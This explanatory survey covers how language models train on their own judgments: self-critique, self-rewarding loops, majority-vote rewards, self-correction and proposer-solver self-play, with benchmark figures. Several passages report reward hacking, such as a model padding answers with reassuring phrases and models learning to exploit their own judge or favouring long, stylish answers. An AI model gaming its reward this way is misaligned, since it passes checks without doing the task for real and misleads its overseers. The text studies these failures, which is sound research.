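Anthropic used self-critique at scale in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The company wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests, but did not want to pay people to label large numbers of harmful answers. It wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and trained the model in two stages.

1. **Criticise and revise.** The model answers a request designed to provoke something harmful. A prompt then gives it one of the principles and asks it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. After several rounds of this, training teaches the model to give the revised answer straight away.
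2. **Compare.** The retrained model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that follows a principle better. These choices train a preference model, a network that predicts which answer would win, and its score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also more often explained its objections instead of refusing evasively. But people still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness. Too much training led to reward hacking, in which the model added the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers to harmful requests.

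*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a loop. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and trained it on a few thousand human-written examples. The model then sampled four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected examples for DPO, the method RLHI uses for users' feedback. The newly trained model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

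Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its judgments also agreed slightly more often with human rankings, so it seemed to get better at judging answers as well as writing them. However, the average answer more than doubled in length between the first round and the third. Model judges tend to favour long answers, and these win rates predate AlpacaEval's correction for length, so they probably overstate the improvement.

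*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive, and traces to it a characteristic failure in which the model learns to exploit its own judge.

Later work has simplified the judge or tried to keep it improving. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues found a model's preferences worked about as well as human preferences for training on summaries. Pang and colleagues use no preference model. Their model answers a question and is then prompted to evaluate the answer, and that evaluation serves as the reward. This raised accuracy from 31.2% to 37.1% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

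A judge that never changes stops being useful once the answers differ only in ways it cannot detect. Training it on its own verdicts might just strengthen its biases. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge on pairs of answers whose order they can infer from how the model produced them. In some pairs, the preferred answer comes from a model that has trained to answer such questions, and the rejected one from a copy that has trained only to write difficult questions. In others, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results, and this answer is preferred to one written in a single attempt. For each pair, the judge J learns to reduce

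−log σ( J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻) )

where x is the question, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss falls as the judge scores the preferred answer further above the other.

J-Zero beat the methods it was compared with by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other methods got worse after two. This is among the better evidence that a judge can keep up with the model it trains. But the "zero" in the name refers to the self-play data. The main experiments used an existing reward model as the initial judge, which had already learned standards from preference data outside the loop. Some pairs may also be ranked in the wrong order, since an answer assembled from parts tends to be better than one written in a single attempt but can be worse.

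### The generation-verification gap

AlphaGo Zero also learned without human examples, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game. A model that grades its own answers to a fixed set of questions has no such independent check. If its answers still improve, the improvement must come from something the model could already do, but not reliably.

One possibility is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Someone who can't write a good detective story may still recognise one. Pang and colleagues tested this by asking FLAN-T5, a family of Google models, to write a sentence containing a given set of words and then to say whether the sentence had used them correctly. The smallest version wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time, and its verdicts were right about 42% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the verdict was a yes or no, and always answering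 no would have been right about 73% of the time.

A better test is whether the answers that the judge selects are better than the answers it started with. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. Let f be the model that writes the answers and g the model that judges them. The judge gives answer y to question x a score û_g(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution:

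f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y))

If J is the average true quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct, the gap is

gap(f, g) = J( f[w(û_g)] ) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model, which is then trained to match the reweighted distribution. If the trained model's quality is at most ε below that distribution's, the model has improved by at least gap − ε.

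Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 30% of its attempts. It makes several attempts and picks one to learn from. If its pick is right 80% of the time, the gap between the two rates is 50 percentage points, and training on the picks could in principle raise the model's success rate to 80%. If its pick is right only 30% of the time, the gap is zero. The model is then choosing no better than at random, and training on its picks teaches it nothing about which attempts are correct.

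Even a perfect judge can pick a correct answer only if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct, four independent attempts include a correct one only 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so picking a correct answer 80% of the time takes at least five. Judging 80% of individual attempts correctly is a lower standard than picking a correct answer 80% of the time. If a judge accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones, only 63% of the attempts it accepts are correct.

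Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models, using 128 answers to each question. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the 80% example, the relative gap is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

The smallest models solved a fair number of school-level mathematics problems but had almost no positive gap. With suitable judging methods, the relative gap increased with the computation used to pre-train the model. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before giving a score was more reliable than using the probability it gave to the word "Correct", but every model's most common score was still 10 out of 10. For Qwen2-72B, three judging methods each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and requiring an answer to pass all three raised the gap to 3.7 points.

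Other subjects gave quite different results. On trivia questions, Qwen2-72B answered 41% correctly but had a gap of less than 0.3 points. A model that doesn't know who won an election can't recognise the right name either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited. Checking a completed grid is far easier than filling it in, but the model still has to be able to do the check. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, whereas the 7-billion-parameter version had no positive gap.

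Repeating the process soon stopped helping. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in small and large models. Some of the first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format, which made the answers easier to mark but no more correct. Song and colleagues point out that the loop adds no new information, so expecting it to improve a model indefinitely would be unrealistic.

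### Making the best answers more frequent

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of learning as sharpening, which means shifting a model towards the answers it already rates highest by some measure of its own, such as their probability. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A simple way to sharpen these probabilities is to square them and rescale the results to add up to 1. A then has a probability of 0.78, B 0.20 and C 0.02. Doing this again raises A to 0.94.

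The calculation is the same whether A is right or wrong, so sharpening improves a model only if the answers it rates highest also tend to be its best. The paper argues that in many settings they do, and that models have "hidden knowledge" because finding those answers can take a lot of computation. A model might have to write 50 solutions before it produces one that it rates very highly. Training on such solutions makes them appear on the first attempt, so users wait less and see fewer errors.

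Song and colleagues' results fit this account. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. After several rounds of self-improvement, pass@k rose for small values of k but fell for large ones. The model was more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to find a rare correct answer in many. If its judge rejects unusual solutions, training removes them even when they are right.

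Sharpening could still be very useful for an assistant. If a user wants to write to an estranged brother and one in ten of the assistant's drafts is excellent, training could make such drafts routine, provided the assistant can recognise the excellent ones. But if it prefers smooth apologies that would sound false to the brother, training makes those routine instead.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also grade its answers without explicitly scoring them. It can answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This often works in mathematics, where mistakes tend to produce many different wrong answers.

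*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this agreement to train a model's weights. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the solutions. The model samples 64 answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then uses 32 of the samples to update the weights. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly.

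| Benchmark | Before TTRL | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 (school and competition problems) | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 |

In one experiment with a smaller model, average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of the original majority vote, so the model did more than learn to reproduce its original majority answers. As the model improves, some of its majorities change from wrong to right, and training on one question can help with others. Part of the gain may again come from presentation, with the model learning to reach a clear answer before the length limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model's answers shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620.

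A wrong answer can also win the vote. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Eleven samples share the same wrong answer, three are right, and two contain other errors. *TTRV* (2025), which adapts the idea to models that also process images, rewards each answer by how often it appears and adds a separate term for the model's certainty. Without that term, each of the 11 wrong samples earns 11/16. The last column subtracts the group's average reward, 0.52, from each sample's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.26, as in the training recipe for groups of replies.

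| Answer | Samples | Reward for each | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common wrong answer | 11 | 11/16 = 0.69 | +0.67 |
| The right answer | 3 | 3/16 = 0.19 | −1.28 |
| Two different wrong answers | 1 each | 1/16 = 0.06 | −1.76 |

Training therefore makes the common mistake more likely and the right answer less likely. TTRL's rule has the same effect here because it gives a reward of 1 to each of the 11 wrong samples and 0 to the three right ones. The wrong answer may win 13 votes in the next round and 15 in the one after. Once all 16 samples agree, training on this question can no longer correct the mistake.

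Zuo and colleagues point out that a mistaken majority does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose three of the 16 samples give the same wrong answer, two are right, and the other 11 each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks a wrong answer, but those 11 samples still correctly earn 0. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. This "lucky hit" effect helps explain why TTRL can work on difficult problems. But most of those correct rewards were zeros for wrong answers, and whenever the majority is wrong, every positive reward still goes to a wrong answer.

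Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through training. They found that models could already solve 44.5% of the problems before training and mainly learned to solve them more reliably. Only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solvable, while 21.6% got worse. The 0.7% excludes problems that a model used to solve occasionally and now solves every time, which a user would probably call an improvement. The losses still matter, and average scores can hide them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, although its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

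Early in training, the right answer could often still have won the vote. While Llama's majority answers were still changing, 41.1% of its samples on MATH-500 were correct. Once the majorities had settled, this fell to 3.3%. Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer changes, which requires no answer key, and reduce rewards when the vote is unstable. They also give a small reward to common minority answers and skip many updates on questions where a disputed answer has become dominant. With these changes, Llama averaged 29.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 24.1% for ordinary TTRL. Qwen3-4B, which was stronger to begin with, improved less, averaging 59.7% compared with 57.6%.

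These rules limit the damage from a wrong majority, but they cannot detect that it is wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority may reflect a systematic bias, and that voting discards any useful information in the other answers. Checking answers with an outside tool can help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a tool's result can overturn a popular wrong answer before training rewards it. The tool adds evidence that is missing from the model's own 16 samples, however strongly they agree.

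### When a second look helps

A model can also check a single answer and rewrite it, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. The quality of the rewritten answers matters for training, because a model that learns from its revisions also learns any errors they introduce.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their own answers without outside feedback. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier successes had depended on researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. A deployed assistant can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answers.

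More recent results depend on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback, comparing SAT with BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions. In SAT, the model has to assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The table shows percentages of all questions. The change in accuracy is the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled, apart from rounding.

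| Model and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5 | 2.1 | 34.6 → 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 |
| Mistral Large, BBEH multiple choice | 8.5 | 9.8 | 27.8 → 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8 | 13.3 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 15.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 |

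On SAT, the second attempt corrected about two thirds of the errors on average and hardly ever made a correct answer wrong. On BBEH multiple choice, Mistral and Claude Haiku made about as many correct answers wrong as they fixed wrong ones. Within BBEH, the average gain was larger on task types whose answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65), although language models rated how checkable each type was.

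Some apparent corrections look more like new guesses. Claude Haiku answered 11% of the HLE questions correctly at first, then changed more than three quarters of those answers to wrong ones on its second attempt. Its score still rose slightly, to 13.5%, because it also changed some wrong answers to right ones. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its original clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. Stav and colleagues did not test whether sampling several answers and taking a vote would have worked as well with the same amount of computation, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt rather than from self-criticism.

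Reviewing an answer repeatedly does not solve the problem. In *Mirror Loop*, a study that Chen and colleagues summarise, models criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round raised it again. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that repeated self-correction produces stable answers as the model becomes less uncertain. Stable answers are convenient for training, but a model can also become more certain of a mistake.

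Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It did less to make the translation faithful to the original, and it moved the text towards the reviser's usual way of writing. An assistant that revises the letter to the brother might likewise make the sentences smoother but leave the letter blaming the wrong person.

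### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a system can use to improve itself by how reliable they are.

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker, type system | Applies only to formally stated tasks |
| Execution feedback | Running code against tests | Tests can miss errors |
| Learned judge | Reward model, language model that scores answers | Limited by the judge's ability, and open to exploitation |
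| Unaided self-assessment | Confidence, agreement between samples | Easiest to game, and shares the model's own errors |

They find that systems with more reliable signals have generally improved themselves more. They call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and that caution is justified because the studies they surveyed differ in their models, tasks and amounts of computation. The less reliable signals also cover more tasks. A proof checker can't assess a letter, so an assistant can improve its letters without human readers only by using the signals in the bottom two rows.

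Besides the type of signal, it matters whether the task gives a model something definite to check and whether the model can check it. On SAT, the models improved a great deal using only their own assessment because both were true. Kongsilp's small shopping models, which judged their own purchases every night, improved at first and then declined.

A reliable signal does not guarantee steady progress either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to write code with a genuine pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. When a model also writes its own problems, training can collapse even with a reliable check on the answers if nothing controls which problems it learns from.

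## Models that set their own problems

A model learns less from a fixed set of questions as it improves. It comes to solve some of them every time, while others stay too hard, and in both cases all its attempts at a question earn the same score. If the model also wrote the questions, it could keep them close to its current ability, much as AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength.

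An early form of self-play for language models, SPIN (short for self-play fine-tuning, 2024), left the questions to people. It starts from a collection of human-written prompts and answers. In each round the latest checkpoint answers the prompts, and training teaches the model to tell these answers from the human ones. The method resembles DPO, except that the human answer is always the preferred one and the model's own is always the rejected one. At the start of a round, the average change to the weights is proportional to

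E[∇ log π(y|x)] − E[∇ log π(y′|x)]

where x is a prompt, y the human's answer and y′ the model's. The first term makes the human answers more probable, and the second makes the model's answers less probable. Once the model writes just like the people in the collection, y and y′ come from the same distribution, the two averages are equal and the weights stop changing. SPIN also can't reward an answer for being better than the human one. If the model wrote a finer letter to the brother than the one in the collection, training would still treat the finer letter as the one to avoid.

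Chu and colleagues point out that methods like this remain limited by the data they start with. Proposer-solver training is meant to remove that limit by having the model write the tasks as well as solve them.

1. The proposer reads its instructions, and often some earlier tasks, and writes a batch of new ones.
2. A filter discards tasks that are malformed or repetitive. Such a filter is called a data gate, because it decides which self-written tasks may be used for training.
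3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times.
4. A program, a vote or a judge scores the attempts. Some methods now filter again and keep only tasks of suitable difficulty.
5. The solver earns a reward for each successful attempt. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
6. Training updates the weights for both roles, and the new checkpoint starts the next round.

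### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model both to set problems and to solve them, with ordinary Python as the verifier. Every task comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the resulting output. The solver sees part of the triplet and must supply the rest. The table uses an invented program that adds up a list of numbers and doubles the total.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it has to supply |
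|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 3] | The output, 12 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 12 | Any input that gives 12, such as [1, 2, 3] or [6] |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output. The answer key is therefore reliable even when the proposer could not have solved its own task. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees half of the examples, and Python tests its program on the rest, so a program that only memorises the visible examples will fail.

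The filter first runs each proposed program and discards those that crash or return nothing. It also rejects programs that use certain packages that could harm the computer. It runs each program twice to check that the output stays the same, because random outputs would make correct answers look wrong. Valid tasks go into a store. The proposer later receives a few of them as examples, with an instruction to write something different. The store started with a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged.

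A correct solution earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted response −1. The proposer also loses a point when its program fails the filter. If r̄ is the share of attempts that solve a valid task, the proposer's reward for the task is

0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, so the proposer's rewards on easy deduction tasks, for example, do not affect the solver's training on induction tasks.

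Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a general one and one specialised in code. They tested both on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, and compared them with models trained on human-written problems. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Model | Human-written problems used | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
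|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 in coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

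The coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best previous model, Open-Reasoner-Zero. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen model, and when Absolute Zero started from that same model, it scored 1.8 points lower. That score, 46.8, is almost identical to the 46.7 of Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. A model that sets its own problems can therefore perform about as well as one that learns from tens of thousands of human problems, but these results don't show that it can do better. The benchmarks are also coarse. Two of the six in mathematics are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and the models answered each problem once, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to a competition's score.

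The improvement in mathematics is more surprising because the model had practised only on Python. The coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, whereas models trained on human-written coding problems gained 0.65 on average. Some of its gain may have come from learning to set out an answer properly, as the instruction-trained Qwen already scored 37.0.

Larger models benefited more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2, from 16.0 to 19.2, and reached 20.5 when it trained on human-written mathematics problems instead. Llama also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying. A verifier that checks only the final answer would not discourage such reasoning.

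### R-Zero and the right difficulty

Many questions have a definite answer that no program can easily compute, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not use an executor. It makes two copies of one base model, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct. TTRL uses the same kind of vote, but in *R-Zero* the model writes the questions itself.

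R-Zero's proposer earns most when the solver is most uncertain. If p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the main part of its reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

The proposer also pays a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero reward the proposer using different formulas, which favour different tasks. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at a task, the solve rate is 0.25, and Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. R-Zero gives 1 − 2 × |0.25 − 0.5| = 0.5 if p is also 0.25.

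| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward, if the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero can't detect that two attempts were correct, because it measures only how far the answers agree. If the six wrong answers all differ, the correct answer is the most common, so p is 0.25 and the solver is trained on the correct answer. If the six wrong answers are identical, p is 0.75 and the solver is trained on the wrong answer. The proposer's reward is 0.5 in both cases. Absolute Zero checks the answers with Python, so in both cases it would give the proposer a reward of 0.75 and reward the solver only for the two correct attempts.

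The solver learns most from tasks of medium difficulty because it learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸, which is 99% when q is 0.5, 90% when q is 0.25 and only 8% when q is 0.01. Chu and colleagues cite a proof that the expected improvement from a task has a lower bound that grows with the variance of its rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, that variance is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.5.

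Absolute Zero's formula seems to ignore this, since it pays most for a task that the solver manages once in eight attempts. In practice the limited number of attempts corrects for much of it. A task with a true success rate of 1% will usually produce eight failures and earn the proposer nothing. Averaged over many tasks with success rate q, the reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

which is highest, at about 0.65, when q is 0.26. With 64 attempts the peak would move down to about 6%, so the number of attempts quietly determines how hard the proposer tries to make its tasks.

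*R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning. On the project's website, Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points in general reasoning and OctoThinker-3B had gained 3.65. All gains are relative to the same models before training.

Two later teams reran R-Zero as a baseline for their own methods. Chu and colleagues found somewhat smaller gains for the 4B model, 4.1 points in mathematics and 6.5 in general reasoning. They had tightened the scoring of the general tests, which sometimes marked wrong answers as correct. The two teams got opposite results on instruction following. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Chu and colleagues saw the strictest IFEval score, which requires an answer to obey every instruction exactly, rise from 46.4 to 50.5. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*,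 saw the same measure fall from 43.1 to 37.6. The difference may come from the training set-up, since the G-Zero experiments trained only small adapters, or from the choice of checkpoint, since Chu and colleagues reported each method's scores from just before they began to fall. R-Zero clearly helps with mathematics on Qwen models, but its effect on instruction following is an open question.

It is also unclear how much the proposer's training contributes. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) freezes the proposer's weights. The proposer writes tasks and variations of them, the solver scores the results, and a selection rule favours tasks that suit the solver's current ability. This performed about as well as R-Zero in less than half the training time, so choosing well among self-written tasks may matter more than learning to write them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026)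 still trains the proposer but changes its reward. Several solvers attempt each question, and the proposer gets a higher reward when they disagree.

### Open-ended requests

Neither a program nor a vote can judge the woman's letter to her brother. A vote needs matching answers, and if the assistant writes eight drafts, all eight will be different. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) write that even difficulty is poorly defined for such tasks, because there is no success rate to estimate it from. They surveyed self-play studies and found that most were in subjects where answers can be checked.

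In Language Self-Play, which researchers at Meta published in 2025, one model writes requests and answers them. A judge scores the answers, so the requests can be open-ended. The judge never changes, a limitation that J-Zero was designed to overcome.

G-Zero, from a team that shares its lead author with R-Zero, has no judge in the training loop. Its proposer writes a request together with a hint on how to answer it well. For the letter, the hint might be to open with a shared memory and leave out who was to blame. The solver first answers the request q without the hint h. The method then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the solver has read the hint:

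δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log p(aₜ | q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log p(aₜ | q, h, a₁…aₜ₋₁)]

where a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the answer. This is the calculation from learning by hindsight with the sign reversed and a hint in place of the user's next message. In the example of the user who wanted only YES or NO, the three advantages averaged −0.75, so if the complaint had been a hint, δ would have been 0.75.

A high δ is supposed to mean that the request was hard and that the hint contained something the solver had missed, because a hint changes little if the request is easy or the hint is empty. The proposer's reward is δ minus two penalties. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in the hint beyond the first 200, so a 500-character hint reduces the reward by 0.09. The second grows with the share of similar requests in the batch.

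The solver then answers each request twice, with and without the hint, and trains by DPO to prefer the hinted answer. It doesn't see the hint during this training, so it has to learn to write such answers without it. This training uses only requests in the lower half of δ, although the proposer was trained to make δ high. Huang and colleagues explain that a very high δ may mean that the hint gave the answer away, or that the hinted answer is too unlike the solver's usual writing to learn from safely. The filter made little difference in their tests, with an average score of 34.96 with it and 34.65 without.

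The method never checks that the hinted answer is better. Because δ measures only how much a hint changes the answer, a hint that made the letter gushing could score as well as one that made it honest. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of G-Zero approaches the best policy, but their proof assumes that the pairs are exploratory enough and that few of them rank the worse answer higher.

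### A judge that trains with the writer

J-Zero keeps a judge but trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for repetition. Unlike Absolute Zero's formula, this one gives a high reward for impossible requests, because every answer to them is bad. J-Zero then filters these requests out by training the solver only on those for which its answers received widely varying scores. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 suggest that the solver can do the task but not reliably, while four scores of 0.1 would rule the request out.

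The judge learns from two kinds of pairs. In the first, the solver's answer is treated as better than the proposer's, and in the second, an answer assembled from parts is treated as better than one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues checked these preferences with Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training. Claude chose the solver's answer over the proposer's in 87.9% of first-round comparisons, and this share later fell to about 66% as the requests became harder for both. It chose the assembled answer in only 21.1% of first-round comparisons and in fewer than half until the fourth round, so for three rounds the judge learned the opposite of Claude's preference from most of these pairs. In later rounds, Claude chose the assembled answer in 70% to 80% of comparisons.

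Including the assembled answers still helped. The 4B model's final score on open-ended tasks was 20.8 with them and 18.7 without them. With a frozen judge, it was 16.4. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain came on pairs in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. Because the judge is less swayed by style, it is less open to reward hacking.

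### What outside judges found

A judge's scores are weak evidence about a model trained to raise them, so both teams used other models to score the final answers. The table shows Chu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B-Base, including their own runs of the two earlier methods. The first two rows are win rates against other companies' models, and the last row is a score based on a list of criteria.

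| Benchmark | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 12.9 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 33.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing | 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 31.3 |

The outside judges confirm J-Zero's gain on this model. A larger Qwen model judged AlpacaEval, and Google's Gemma 4 judged the two writing tests. The model's creative writing improved, but from a very low level, and even after training it lost about 96% of its Arena-Hard comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

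G-Zero's results are mixed. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, two rounds of training lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's AlpacaEval score from 8.9 to 8.5 but raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 24.1 to 27.9. Qwen3-8B-Base's clearest gain was in mathematics. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although more than 70% of the training pairs came from advice, writing and other requests outside mathematics and code. Huang and colleagues think the model learned from the hints to break problems down more carefully.

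J-Zero's advantage may also depend on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base has had little training as an assistant, so it can improve a great deal with a reward model that already reflects what people like in an answer. When Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, its average score on open-ended tasks rose only from 17.0 to 17.3. A company improving a finished product would also be starting from a model that already follows instructions.

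An outside judge can also share the weaknesses of the judge used in training. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. On average, each model chose the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a rubric, an explicit list of what to look for, the range rose to 64% to 84%. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for formatting or tone, and its judge has no such rubric. EQ-Bench uses one, so J-Zero's gain there is probably better evidence that the writing improved. Human readers would be a stronger test.

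### What "zero data" leaves out

All of these methods except SPIN are described by their developers as needing no training data, meaning that the loop itself uses no collection of human-written tasks or answers. They all start from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text, and each also relies on some other outside input.

| Method | What decides which answers are good | Other outside help |
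|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Human answers | Human prompts |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Three task formats and one trivial program |
| R-Zero | The solver's majority vote | Instructions and rules against repetition |
| Language Self-Play | A fixed judge | Prompts for the two roles |
| G-Zero | The effect of a hint | A list of request types and two worked examples |
| J-Zero | A judge that started as a ready-made reward model | A prompt adapted from G-Zero's |

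In G-Zero, a person has already decided what kinds of task the model should practise and shown it what a good one looks like. The prompts list the types of request to write, from emails and travel plans to role-play, and limit mathematics and logic to about one in six. One of the worked examples is a resignation email with a hint to begin with specific thanks.

Without examples, a proposer relies on what it learned in pre-training. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 requests each and found that the kinds of request differed markedly between models. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. When the researchers drew on a whole set of human-written tasks for the prompts, the score reached 29.1.

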